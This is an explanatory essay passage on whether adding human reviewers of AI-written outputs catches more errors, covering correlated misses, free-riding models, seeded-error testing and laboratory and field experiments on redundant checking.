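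A practical compromise is to have the second reviewer record a verdict before seeing the first reviewer's. The office keeps two separate judgments, and the reviewers can still discuss why they disagree. Blinding the second reviewer also removes one reason to make less effort, though that reviewer will usually know that a colleague has looked. But blinding cannot remove the shared difficulty in Eckhardt and Lee's model, which arises even though the programmers never see each other's work. If one error in ten is invisible to every reviewer, two blinded reviewers still let through 5.6 bad outputs.

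### Different skills and different evidence

To reduce that number, the second reviewer must find different things difficult. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends Eckhardt and Lee's model to programs developed by different methods and shows that the difference makes joint failures less likely. The same reasoning applies to reviewers with different expertise. Suppose a programmer misses 35% of security errors and 5% of calculation errors, while a security specialist does the reverse, and the bad outputs contain equal numbers of each. Both miss 20% overall. Two programmers together miss about 6% of the errors, but a programmer and a specialist miss

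0.35 × 0.05 = 1.75%.

Reviewers who tend to miss different errors would let through 0.9 bad outputs out of 50, fewer than the two expected from independent reviewers.

Reviewers do not always need different training to make different mistakes. In the forecasting tournament, *Smart Alone, Blind Together* found that people with the same training shared no more errors than people with different training. The results for the lung-cancer trainees are mixed. Learning with the AI increased their committees' shortfall, but a typical trainee who learned with it shared each mistake with about 41 others in a group of 84, compared with 47 for trainees who had no AI help.

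Giving reviewers different evidence may help more than choosing people with different backgrounds. Downer describes how US Navy navigators compare a position from satellites with one from landmarks, and how some aircraft measure altitude by air pressure, radar and GPS. For an AI-written legal brief, one lawyer could read the argument while another looks up every cited case without relying on the AI's summary. For code, one person could read the change while another writes tests from the original requirements.

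Suppose the five invisible bad outputs in the running example are invisible only because both reviewers read the same AI summary. If the second reviewer reads the source documents instead, and catches four of those five but no more of the rest than before, the pair lets through about 1.6 bad outputs. If both reviewers keep using the summary and a third reviewer reads it too, 5.1 get through.

Separate sources can still share errors. Downer notes that extreme temperatures tend to coincide with extremes of pressure and moisture, so instruments that measure different things may fail in the same weather. Two reviewers who check a claim on different websites may likewise read copies of the same mistaken article.

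## Why reviewers may free-ride on one another

A second reviewer who works from different sources can catch errors the first one missed, but only if they take the time to read those sources. Someone who knows that a colleague will check the same draft has less reason to do that reading. In the guard calculation, Sagan assumed how much each added colleague would reduce a guard's effectiveness. Economists try to derive the loss from what each person gains and loses by working. They call the problem moral hazard in teams, meaning the incentive to cut effort when an employer sees or rewards only the team's joint result.

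### Dividing a joint result

Holmstrom's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) gives the standard result. If a team divides all its earnings among its members and nobody can observe how hard each one worked, no rule for dividing the earnings gives every member a reason to work as hard as would be best for the team.

Suppose two reviewers can each be careful or careless. Being careful takes a reviewer $60 worth of effort and saves the team $100, so both should be careful. If they split the savings equally, two careful reviewers get $100 each, or $40 after subtracting their effort. But a reviewer who turns careless still gets half of the colleague's $100, which is $50 for no effort. Each does better by being careless, whatever the other does, because being careful adds only $50 to a reviewer's own share and takes $60 worth of effort.

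Changing the shares does not solve the problem. Members work the right amount if they stop when the least pay they would accept for another hour equals what that hour would add to the team's earnings. They will do this only if each member's pay rises by a full dollar for every extra dollar the team earns. With two members, the team would have to pay out two dollars for each extra dollar it earned.

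Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, notes that this argument covers only rules under which pay changes smoothly, and proves the result for all others. If one member slacks slightly and earnings fall by a dollar, nobody can tell who slacked. To deter everyone, the rule must cut each member's pay by at least what that member would save by slacking, which is about a dollar at the best level of effort. A team of five would therefore need to cut total pay by about five dollars when earnings fall by one, which it cannot do if it always pays out everything it earns.

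The solution is to let some of the money go to someone outside the team. In the example, an employer could pay each reviewer $70 if the team saves the full $200, and nothing otherwise. A careless reviewer then saves $60 but loses $70 in pay. Holmstrom argues that this gives firms with outside owners an advantage over partnerships, which have no outsider to keep the money when the team falls short.

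This kind of group penalty is fragile. A reviewer who expects the other to be careless knows that the team will miss its target anyway, so both may end up careless. The reviewers also know, awkwardly, that the employer keeps $100 when one of them fails and only $60 when both succeed. *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) found that the penalty does not generally produce the right effort if the members dislike risk.

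Even diligent reviewers miss some errors, so penalizing everyone whenever an error gets through would sometimes punish people who did their jobs properly. Rasmusen and Zenger (1990) argue in *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts* that small teams can have more efficient incentive contracts than large ones when an employer sees only joint output.

### When each reviewer either checks or skips

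Holmstrom's theorem implies that effort will be too low, but not whether three reviewers who each slack a little catch more errors than one who doesn't slack. The simplest model of this is a game Diekmann (1985) used in *Volunteer's Dilemma* to study situations where one volunteer is enough to help everybody.

Each reviewer can check an output properly, which takes time and effort *c*, or approve it unread. For now, assume that a proper check always finds the error. If nobody checks, each reviewer expects to lose *L*, the chance that the output is bad multiplied by the harm to that reviewer. Since *c* is less than *L*, a lone reviewer always checks.

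With *n* reviewers who cannot coordinate, suppose that each one skips with probability *s*. A reviewer who checks pays *c* for certain. A reviewer who skips loses *L* only if all the others skip too, which happens with probability *s*ⁿ⁻¹. If checking were the cheaper choice, everyone would check, and then each would prefer to skip. If skipping were cheaper, nobody would check, and then each would prefer to check. In a symmetric equilibrium, where everyone follows the same strategy, the two choices must therefore cost the same:

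*c* = *L* × *s*ⁿ⁻¹.

This gives *s* = (*c*/*L*)^(1/(*n*−1)), so the chance that nobody checks is

*s*ⁿ = (*c*/*L*)^(*n*/(*n*−1)).

The table shows the results when a check costs a tenth of the expected loss.

| Reviewers | Chance that a given reviewer skips | Average number of checks per output | Chance that nobody checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 10% | 1.8 | 1% |
| 3 | 32% | 2.1 | 3.2% |
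| 5 | 56% | 2.2 | 5.6% |
| 10 | 77% | 2.3 | 7.7% |

Ten reviewers do more than twice as much checking as one, yet leave one output in 13 unread. The extra work goes into outputs that several people happen to check. As the team grows, the chance that nobody checks an output approaches *c*/*L*, or 10% here. *Modeling Helping Behavior in Emergency Evacuations Using Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (2020) finds the same limit for people evacuating a building who must decide whether to stop for an injured person.

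The reviewers gain nothing from skipping. Because checking and skipping cost the same, each reviewer's expected cost is *c*, the same as if everyone checked every output. They would do much better if one of them always checked and the others never did. This is also an equilibrium, since the person who checks has no reason to stop and the others have no reason to start. But it requires everyone to know whose turn it is, so a rota that names one reviewer per output could eliminate unread outputs with only one check each.

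A rota helps less when one reviewer is not enough to catch an error. *Shared rewarding overcomes defection traps in generalized volunteer's dilemmas* (2013) describes a volunteer's dilemma in which at least *k* people must volunteer, and those who do bear the burden even if too few others join them. Suppose an error shows up only when an engineer has checked the design and an accountant has checked the budget. Either check is wasted without the other, so both people may skip theirs.

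Ginzburg (2025), in *Fact-Finding in Social Networks*, notes that the game's two main predictions hold under many changes to its assumptions: in larger groups, each person is less likely to volunteer, and the chance that anyone volunteers is lower. Laboratory experiments support the first prediction but typically not the second.

### Checks that can fail

One of these results depends on the assumption that a check always works. If one reviewer is perfect, a second can only do harm. The reviewers in the running example catch 80% of bad outputs when they check, so a second reviewer could catch some that the first misses.

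Let *m* be the chance that one reviewer fails to stop a bad output, either by skipping it or by checking it and missing the error. An extra check now prevents a loss only if it finds the error and everyone else fails to stop it. Reviewers are therefore indifferent between checking and skipping when

*c* = 0.8 × *L* × *m*ⁿ⁻¹.

With *c* still a tenth of *L*, this gives *m*ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.125. For two reviewers, *m* would have to be 12.5%, but it cannot fall below 20% even if they check everything. The benefit of checking therefore exceeds its cost, so both always check, and free-riding begins only when a third reviewer is added.

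| Reviewers | Share of outputs each one checks | False approvals with free-riding | False approvals if everyone always checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 100% | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 81% | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 51% | 3.7 | less than 0.1 |
| 10 | 26% | 5.0 | almost none |

Two reviewers work best in this game, and even ten do better than one. The game therefore supports Sagan's warning about large teams more strongly than it supports a warning against ever adding a second reviewer. When every reviewer must approve an output, free-riding also reduces false rejections, because people who approve an output unread cannot wrongly reject it. With three reviewers, false rejections fall from about 135 to 111.

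The approval rule also matters. If any one reviewer can approve the work, a careful reviewer cannot make up for a careless one. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* studies a similar case, in which a system is only as reliable as its least diligent member. If the members are identical, adding more of them does not necessarily reduce anyone's effort below the best level, but they may all slack if they expect the others to.

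### When reviewers choose how long to look

Most reviewers neither read every word nor approve blindly. They decide how long to spend. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, provides a model of this decision for one person checking an AI-written draft, based on search theory from the 1940s and 1950s. If the draft contains an error, the chance of still not having found it falls exponentially with time:

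e^(−*T*/τ),

where *T* is the time spent and τ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. When τ is 5 minutes, every 3.5 minutes of checking halves the chance of missing it.

Let *b* be the share of drafts that are bad and *L* the loss from an error that escapes, measured in minutes. Lijo's model also includes the time needed to repair an error, which is left out here for simplicity. The reviewer chooses *T* to minimize the time spent plus the expected loss:

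*T* + *bL* e^(−*T*/τ).

The reviewer should stop when another minute of checking reduces the expected loss by exactly one minute. That happens when

(*bL*/τ) e^(−*T*/τ) = 1,

so the share of errors missed is

e^(−*T*/τ) = τ/(*bL*).

If the loss is 600 minutes and 10% of drafts are bad, this is 5/(0.1 × 600), or about 8%, and the reviewer spends 12.4 minutes on each draft.

Lijo's model covers one person but extends easily to a team. If *n* reviewers search independently, the chance that all of them miss an error is e^(−*T*/τ), where *T* is now their combined time. If each reviewer would bear the full loss of 600 minutes, each faces the same stopping condition as a lone reviewer, with total time in place of individual time. The team therefore spends 12.4 minutes altogether and misses 8% of errors, however many members it has. Varian reached the same conclusion for teams of identical programmers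 or administrators whose combined effort determines whether a computer system works.

If the reviewers instead split the loss, each stands to lose only *L*/*n*. Replacing *L* with *L*/*n* in the stopping condition gives a miss rate of

*n*τ/(*bL*),

which rises in proportion to the number of reviewers.

| Reviewers | Total time if each bears the full loss | Errors missed | Total time if they split the loss | Errors missed |
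|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.4 minutes | 8% | 12.4 minutes | 8% |
| 2 | 12.4 | 8% | 9.0 | 17% |
| 3 | 12.4 | 8% | 6.9 | 25% |
| 5 | 12.4 | 8% | 4.4 | 42% |
| 12 | 12.4 | 8% | 0 | 100% |

The results in the second pair of columns are worse than any in the volunteer's dilemma. Two people who share the blame miss twice as many errors as one person who bears it alone, and teams of twelve do not check at all. In the first pair of columns, free-riding exactly cancels the benefit of adding people. Whether that is a failure depends on how many people an escaped error harms. If the error takes 600 minutes from the office in total, 12.4 minutes of checking is the right amount for any size of team. If it takes 600 minutes from every member, three reviewers should together check for 17.9 minutes and miss under 3% of errors.

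Shared blame also changes how a team responds to better AI. In Lijo's model, a reviewer who knows the AI's error rate spends less time checking as errors become rarer, so the share of all drafts that reach clients with errors stays the same. This share is τ/*L*, or about 0.8% in the example. Once the AI's error rate falls below it, checking is no longer worth the reviewer's time. When three reviewers split the loss, the share is 2.5%, so they would stop reading drafts from an AI that is wrong 2% of the time. A lone reviewer would still spend over four minutes on each of those drafts.

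Reviewers who bear the full loss can also do worse than one person if they overestimate each other. Suppose two reviewers each expect the other to catch 80% of errors. Each then acts as if only 2% of drafts contained an error that the other would miss, and spends only long enough to catch 58% of errors. Together they miss about 17%, twice as many as a lone reviewer. Lijo finds the same pattern when one person trusts an AI system too much. The work gets faster but worse, and measuring how long it takes shows only the gain in speed.

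Lijo tested parts of the one-person model by having an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, check financial figures against company filings. The prompt gave the cost of each lookup, the cost of releasing an error and the drafter's error rate. In 96% of 120 reviews, the AI looked up either every line or none, which resembles the volunteer's dilemma more than gradual searching. When the true error rate was 30%, telling the reviewer that it was 3% raised the share of briefs released with a wrong figure from zero to 22.5%. The reviewer was an AI working alone, so the result offers little guidance on how people behave in teams.

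### Easy errors and laborious ones

The two models give different answers because they make different assumptions about how reviewers benefit from checking. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005), a short working paper that formalizes Sagan's argument, covers both possibilities. Each team member chooses their own chance *f* of missing an error. A lower *f* takes more effort, and if all of them miss the error, each receives the full punishment.

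Cheng proves that each member checks less carefully as the team grows. Adding people makes the team more reliable only if the elasticity of the marginal cost of checking is greater than 1. This means that when *f*, a member's chance of missing an error, is 1% lower, the cost of a further small reduction in *f* is more than 1% higher.

A simple family of cost curves shows how the cases fit together. If the marginal cost is proportional to *f*^(−*a*), the elasticity is always *a*, and the condition for equilibrium gives the team a miss rate of

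*r*^(*n*/(*n* − 1 + *a*)),

where *r* compares the cost of checking with the expected loss. Setting *a* to zero gives the formula for the volunteer's dilemma, in which larger teams miss more. Setting it to 1 gives exponential searching, in which the size of the team makes no difference.

When *a* is 2, each halving of the miss rate takes twice as much effort as the one before. If a lone reviewer would miss 8% of errors, two would miss 3.6% and three would miss 2.4%. Even if they split the punishment, two would miss 5.8% and three 5.5%. Fatigue could make effort rise this way, since a tired reviewer catches few more errors in another half hour, while a fresh one catches many in the first few minutes. In that case, a second reviewer is worth having despite some free-riding.

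But the same curve could arise because some errors are harder to catch than others. In that case, the calculation is too optimistic, because reviewers tend to miss the same hard errors, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

Ginzburg reaches a related conclusion about voters who look for facts and share what they find. When more people are connected, each searches less but has more contacts who may find something. People become better informed about facts that usually turn up early in a search, such as how a politician voted, but worse informed about those that are unlikely to turn up without a lot of work, such as whether the politician is corrupt.

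By the same reasoning, five reviewers who free-ride may still notice a wrong date in an AI-written report. But if finding an error in its statistical model requires spending a day rebuilding the model, they may be less likely to find it than one responsible person, because each can reasonably hope that someone else will do the rebuilding.

### Who checks last

So far the reviewers have been alike and have chosen their effort at the same time. Varian also considers people with different stakes. When the outcome depends on total effort, the person with the most to gain relative to the burden of the work does all of it.

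Reviewers can miss more errors when they work in turn and the second can see how much the first has done. Suppose a senior reviewer would lose 600 minutes from an escaped error and a junior one 300. If they choose how much to check at the same time, the senior reviewer does all the checking, and the pair miss 8% of errors. If the senior reviewer goes first, however, it is better for them to leave all the checking to the junior one, who will spend 9 minutes on the draft and miss 17%. The senior reviewer then expects to lose 10 minutes, compared with about 17 from checking the draft personally.

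If the junior reviewer goes first, the senior one cannot pass the work on and checks for the full 12.4 minutes. Varian concludes that reviewing in sequence is never more reliable than reviewing simultaneously, and that the person with less at stake should go first. This assumes that the second reviewer knows how much checking the first has done, but in many offices the second reviewer sees only an approval.

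Ting models similar incentives in government, where a political leader decides how many agencies should handle a task and the agencies may not share the leader's goals. Redundancy can help the leader when none of the agencies shares those goals. It is less helpful if even one agency has similar goals, because several agencies may then achieve less than one as each leaves the work to others. Adding reviewers to an office may similarly make its one conscientious reviewer less careful, if that reviewer starts to rely on the others. Ting also finds that a second agency can be unnecessary if the leader can take the job away from the first.

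### Shirking that has nothing to do with colleagues

A team can produce poor reviews even if nobody relies on anyone else. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (Hakobyan, 2026) models academic referees who can decline an invitation, read the paper, or submit a plausible report written by AI. Referees differ in conscientiousness, and their payoff does not depend on what the other referees do.

While AI-written reports are unconvincing, only conscientious people accept invitations to review, and they all read the paper. Once the AI reports become convincing enough, accepting and submitting one without reading the paper is more attractive than declining. Everyone then accepts, and the share of reviewers who read the paper drops suddenly, from 100% to 12.5% in Hakobyan's illustrative calibration. The editor receives plenty of reports but learns much less from them.

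Extra referees are then a poor remedy. If each has a 12.5% chance of reading the paper, two referees give a 23% chance that at least one does, and it would take about 12 to raise that to 80%. The editor also would not know which reports to believe. In the model, the best number of referees may rise when shirking begins, but it falls to one, the minimum allowed, as AI reports approach perfection. Screening helps somewhat, since an editor who could identify and discard half of the shirkers' reports would raise the share of real ones from 12.5% to 22%.

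Overwork can also lead reviewers to skip outputs, even if they are not counting on a colleague. In *Queue & AI* (2026), a reviewer ignores any output whose risk of error seems below a threshold, and the threshold rises when the reviewer's time is scarce. In one example, it goes from about 11% to 33% as the queue becomes more congested. If an office doubles its reviews without hiring anyone, its reviewers may therefore start skipping outputs they would once have read.

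### Scoring reviewers individually

All the team models above depend on reviewers being rewarded or punished for what the team lets through. If an office can measure what each person catches, the incentive to free-ride weakens or disappears.

Only the reviewer knows whether a review really took place. *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2010) illustrates this problem with Ann, a restaurant owner who hires Bob to compare the cash in the till with the night's bills. If Ann pays Bob for reporting a mismatch, he can report one without counting. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he still has no reason to count. Penalties on a whole team also fail, because a monitor whose findings nobody can verify will report that all is well.

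In Rahman's solution, Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights she pays him only if he does not. Bob has to count the money to know which answer will earn his wage. Airport security uses the same idea when it projects images of bombs onto the screens of baggage inspectors. The equivalent for reviewers of AI outputs is a seeded error, a known mistake that someone places among real outputs.

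Seeded errors change a reviewer's choice in the volunteer's dilemma because the penalty for missing one does not depend on what colleagues do. If a check takes 5 minutes and one output in 50 contains a seeded error, checking is worthwhile when the penalty for a miss is equivalent to more than 250 minutes of work, even if the reviewer is sure that a colleague will look. As with Bob, the office must also penalize reviewers who reject good outputs, or they could pass the test by rejecting everything. The scheme fails if people who know where the seeded errors are tell the reviewers, as Rahman acknowledges.

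Another approach is to reward checking itself. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models workers who decide whether to hand a task to AI and how closely to inspect the result. In the model, rewarding observable inspection leads more workers to check and reduces the range of cases in which using AI lowers quality, though the benefit varies with a worker's abilities. Checking would be easier to fake in an office that can observe only how long a document stayed open.

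### Separate stakes and professional norms

Reviewers with separate stakes each answer for their own misses, even when a colleague catches the error in time. In the graded model, a reviewer who loses 600 minutes for each error they miss checks for 12.4 minutes, whatever the team's size. Two such reviewers miss 0.7% of errors if they search independently, compared with 8% when they can rely on each other. Blinded review makes this scoring easier because comparing the separate verdicts reveals errors that only one reviewer caught, though errors that both miss stay hidden until they cause trouble.

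If the office loses 600 minutes to each escaped error, the second reviewer spends 12.4 minutes per draft to prevent an average loss of only 4.6 minutes. The extra review saves time overall only when an escaped error takes up more than about 1,600 minutes. Below that level, the office would be better off making one person responsible for each draft.

Dividing the work can also discourage free-riding, because each reviewer answers for a different part. If one lawyer is responsible for the citations in a brief and another for the argument, neither can leave the job to the other. However, each part then gets one check instead of two.

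Finally, reviewers may care about doing the work properly. Suppose that skipping a check bothers a reviewer half as much as the effort of doing it. In the volunteer's dilemma, this has the same effect as halving *c*, and the chance that none of ten reviewers checks an output falls from 7.7% to 3.6%. If skipping bothers reviewers more than the effort of checking, they all check.

It may be hard to make reviewers do their job without relying on ethical motives. *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) models a chain of guardians who watch one another, have no ethical motives and can bribe their neighbors in the chain to overlook a failure. If rewards and punishments are limited in size, no system of incentives makes the guardians do their job. The model makes the strong assumption that neighbors can always strike a deal, which is true of few offices. But testing reviewers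 with planted errors and scoring them individually also requires somebody to plant the errors and count the misses honestly, and adding a layer of paid supervisors leaves open who checks the supervisors.

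## Experiments on people who know others are checking

Psychologists call this kind of free-riding social loafing, which they define as putting less effort into a task in a team than one would alone. The definition covers both people who deliberately put in less effort, as the economists' models assume, and people who feel less responsible without noticing it. Experiments can show whether social loafing happens among people who check for errors, and whether two checkers still do better than one.

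### Two people watching one machine

Much of the direct evidence comes from psychologists at the Technical University of Berlin, who simulated the control room of a chemical plant on a computer. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) had 36 people, nearly all students, do three jobs at once for 48 minutes. They ordered chemicals, changed coolant and monitored an automatic system that diagnosed the state of reaction chambers. To verify a diagnosis, they had to click on two readings before the chamber disappeared from the screen. Some participants did all three jobs alone. Others shared the monitoring with a partner behind a partition and knew that the researchers would evaluate only the team's joint result.

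People working alone verified an average of 112 of the 144 diagnoses, while people with a partner verified an average of 85 each. Together, partners covered 125, which was not significantly more than one person working alone. If both partners had checked as often as people working alone and had skipped diagnoses independently, they would have covered about 137. Free-riding therefore eliminated about half of the gain a second person could have added. The experiment had too few participants to show whether the other half was a real gain or chance.

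The effect also grew over the session, as people working alone checked slightly more and people with a partner checked slightly less. After the first eight minutes, the pairs' advantage had almost disappeared.

The automatic system in this experiment never failed, so the researchers could count checks but not missed errors. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), Dietlind Cymek reported two further experiments that measured both. People who shared the monitoring and expected the researchers to evaluate only the team found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the pairs' combined performance was no better than one person's. People in other pairs, who expected feedback on their individual performance, monitored about as carefully as people working alone, and these pairs did better than one person.

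If each reviewer catches 25% fewer bad outputs when a colleague is also checking, adding a second reviewer helps little. In the running example, a reviewer who catches 80% of bad outputs alone would catch 60% with a colleague. If two such reviewers miss errors independently, they let through 8 of the 50 bad outputs, compared with 10 for one reviewer working alone. A modest tendency to miss the same errors would cancel the remaining benefit.

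The effect of feedback fits Holmstrom's account, in which people work less hard because an employer sees only the joint result. Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013), in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, had already found a similar pattern among 46 people. Those with a partner checked less and were more likely to miss a surprise failure, but the effect was smaller if they expected the researchers to track each person's performance and report it back. The prospect of a bad score changed how people worked in these experiments, even though one could lead to little more than embarrassment.

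Two aviation studies, by Skitka and colleagues in 2000 and Mosier and colleagues in 2001, also found that two-person crews were no better than individuals at noticing automation failures. But Cymek and colleagues point out that the 2000 study did not measure how much each person monitored. The crew members may have put in less effort, or they may have tried hard and missed the same failures.

### One checker after another

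Office reviewers more often work in turn, and the second may know what the first decided. In *Redundant systems influences on performance*, Conte and Jacobs (1997) describe an experiment in which people checked documents for errors. People spent less time and missed more errors when they followed a highly reliable checker, but not when they followed a less reliable one.

*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) summarizes experiments that Cymek and Dietrich Manzey published in 2022 comparing blinded and nonblinded review. Participants checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks. Under blinded review, neither the first nor the second checker reduced their effort. When second checkers could see the verdicts of a highly reliable first checker, they checked much less and missed more defects. They did not put the saved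 effort into the other tasks. Pairs still found more defects than individuals under both arrangements.

Cymek's 2024 experiments removed the other tasks. Participants searched for the letter E among many Fs in blurry images resembling mammograms. They moved a small window over each image to sharpen it, so the computer could record where they looked and for how long. There were 36 Es in 320 images, or nine in each quarter of the session. About 60 people took part in each experiment, a third of them working alone.

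In the nonblinded experiment, the second inspectors saw marks they thought their partner had made. The marks actually followed a script, with every E marked correctly in the first three quarters of the session and none marked in the last. The table therefore gives the number of Es found in the last quarter for that experiment, and the average per quarter for the blinded one.

| | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector | Pair |
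|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded: Es found, out of nine | 3.6 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 6.4 |
| Nonblinded: Es found, out of nine | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 6.1 |
| Nonblinded: seconds per image | 7.6 | 8.9 | 7.0 | 16.0 |
| Nonblinded: false alarms per session | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 4.3 |

Cymek found no sign of free-riding under blinded review. Pairs found 71% of the Es, compared with 40% for people working alone. Two independent inspectors with the same catch rates as the team members would have found about 73%, so partners both missed the same E only slightly more often than chance would produce.

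When the second inspectors could see the first inspectors' marks, they spent significantly less time on each image than the first inspectors did. The first inspectors, who knew that a colleague would see their marks, worked slightly longer than people working alone, but neither group differed significantly from people working alone. The pairs again found about two-thirds of the Es. Showing the first verdict may make the first reviewer more careful and the second less so, which would explain why the pairs did about equally well in both experiments.

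These results weaken the case for blinding a little. But with about 20 people in each group, the experiments could reliably detect only large differences, so they could easily have missed a moderate amount of free-riding. The partner's lapse was also unusually easy to notice because the script stopped all the marks at once. A real colleague would miss an occasional error among many correct marks.

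Cymek suggests that people may free-ride more when they have other work to do, as participants did in the chemical plant experiment. If so, a programmer who reviews a colleague's code between other tasks is more likely to free-ride than someone who only reviews. The experiments also differed in other ways, so they do not isolate the effect of workload.

### When the first checker is a machine

In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), the partner's errors were harder to notice. Forty-two students inspected images of circuit boards for defects, either alone or after a robot arm had apparently inspected them. The robot's marks were perfect for the first three quarters of the session. In the last quarter, it marked 19 defects and missed five. Students working with the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five, while students working alone found 4.2.

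Yet both groups uncovered about the same area of the boards, spent about the same time and said they had tried hard. The researchers suspect that people with a robot partner kept looking but took in less of what they saw. An office that judged its reviewers by time spent on each document would not have noticed the difference.

Free-riding is only one explanation. For most of the session, every unmarked area had been free of defects, so the students had good reason to expect none there. They may have become less alert for that reason, rather than because they were leaving the work to a partner. The result is also based on just five defects per person.

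For *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) paid online participants to judge whether statements were true and showed some of them an AI system's estimate. People put in less effort when the AI was confident, but this had only a small effect on the precision of what they worked out for themselves.

Spending less time on cases where the AI is confident can be sensible if its confidence is usually justified. People in this experiment gave too much weight to their own judgment in those cases and would have been more accurate if they had followed the AI. The danger for a reviewer is the AI's occasional confident mistake, and a small average loss of precision could hide a larger loss on those few cases.

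### Why a bonus may do nothing

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) found that offering people a bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference to how many errors they caught. If people check less because checking doesn't pay, the bonus should have made them check more. The 2,784 participants each checked ten greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. They received £1.95, and the researchers offered half of them another £0.75 if their accuracy was in the top 10%.

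This is a weak test of the incentive account. For someone with an average chance of winning, the bonus was worth 7.5 pence for about nine minutes' work, less than 4% of the basic pay. Beck and colleagues suggest that the bonus may have been too small or seemed out of reach, or that people were already doing their best. Participants caught 82% of errors such as a wrong digit, but only 31% of those that required them to understand the reporting rules. Someone who doesn't understand the rules can't catch the second kind just by trying harder.

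Another part of the same experiment suggests that people did respond to how much effort a rejection took. Half of the participants had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's, and this half rejected fewer figures. They let more errors through but also wrongly rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no lower. A review form that requires a written reason for each rejection, but not for an approval, might have the same effect.

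The participants also worked alone, so they had no colleague to rely on. In the chemical-plant experiments, individual feedback brought people with partners back to about the level of people working alone, but not above it. Individual scoring may therefore restore the effort people lose when they share a task, even if a prize adds nothing for people who already work alone.

### Two pilots and one identification

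On April 14, 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The lead pilot flew past the helicopters, mistook them for Hinds, a Soviet-designed type that Iraq used, and asked the wingman to confirm. The wingman made a separate pass and radioed that he saw two aircraft. The lead pilot took this as confirmation. The wingman later told investigators that he had not positively identified the helicopters. He had expected Hinds because of the lead pilot's call, and had seen nothing to contradict it.

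The attack therefore went ahead after two visual passes but only one identification, which was wrong. The lead pilot took the wingman's reply as a second judgment, but the wingman had treated the first judgment as settled.

The wingman did fly past to look, so it would be unfair to call this laziness. He was more like the second inspectors who could see their partner's marks. He was also the lead pilot's squadron commander, so rank does not easily explain his deference. If the lead pilot had asked what the helicopters were, instead of asking him to confirm that they were Hinds, the wingman would have had to identify them himself or admit that he could not. A second reviewer who only has to click "confirm" is in a position similar to the wingman's.

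One disaster cannot show how often second pilots fail, because few people hear about it when a wingman corrects a mistaken identification and no one is shot down.

### Counting reviewers in software

In *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) compared code inspection teams of different sizes at the telecommunications company Lucent while its developers were writing a real product. Over 18 months, the researchers randomly assigned one, two or four reviewers to each team, drawing them mostly from a pool of 11 experienced developers. A second team also inspected some pieces of code. Across 88 inspections, neither the size nor the number of teams significantly affected how many defects the reviewers found.

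The experiment provides better evidence about the difference between two and four reviewers than about that between one and two. Having one person inspect the code once worked so badly that the researchers stopped it after seven inspections, to protect the product. They also could not count the defects everyone missed. They compared the number found per thousand lines of code, which depends on how many defects the programmer made as well as on how well the reviewers looked.

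Free-riding could explain why four reviewers found no more defects than two did, but the evidence is indirect. Larger teams spent significantly more hours in total, whereas in one model of free-riding the total stays the same, though some of the extra hours came from having more people in the same meeting. Reviewers often found entirely different defects, so duplicated work does not easily explain the result. Perhaps each reviewer looked less carefully in a larger team, or perhaps the measure was too rough to show a real improvement.

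In Google's Chromium browser project, files that more developers had reviewed were more likely to have security vulnerabilities, even after accounting for file size. Meneely, Neuberger and colleagues (2014) reported this in *An empirical investigation of socio-technical code review metrics and security vulnerabilities*, which analyzed more than 159,000 code reviews and 667 vulnerabilities discovered after release. The finding may not mean that extra reviewers made the software worse.

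But nobody assigned reviewers to these files at random. Complicated or risky code attracts more reviewers, and file size captures only part of that risk. The same pattern could appear even if every added reviewer prevented some vulnerabilities.

Meneely and colleagues also found that files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had helped review earlier security fixes. This is better evidence that the choice of reviewer matters. If managers tend to send risky code to people with security experience, the comparison would understate how much those people help.

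### From students to professionals

The Berlin participants were mostly students and other young adults who worked for an hour or two with a stranger or a robot. They had little to lose by missing an error. A radiologist or lawyer who misses one can harm a patient or client and damage their own career, and that risk should discourage free-riding. Professionals also have training that may help them catch errors students would miss.

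Other differences suggest that free-riding could be worse at work. People in a laboratory know that researchers are watching, while reviewers on a long, routine shift may get little feedback. Reviewers at work also have time to learn which colleagues to trust. Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?* reports that Cymek considers the laboratory setting the main limitation of the robot experiment and wants to test skilled workers in real workplaces.

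Errors are also much rarer in many real jobs than in the experiment. One image in ten contained an E, while breast screening finds three to five cancers per 1,000 cases. Cymek notes that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In the running example, bad outputs are much rarer by the time the second reviewer looks, so that person may catch less than 80% of them even without free-riding.

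Evidence from professionals is mixed. According to Cymek, some studies of breast screening found that two radiologists detect slightly more cancers than one, another found no difference, and another found that extra false alarms outweighed the benefit. A Dutch study by Klompenhouwer and colleagues found that blinded second readings detected marginally more cancers than nonblinded ones but also produced slightly more false alarms. None of these studies measured effort, so they cannot show whether the radiologists relied on one another.

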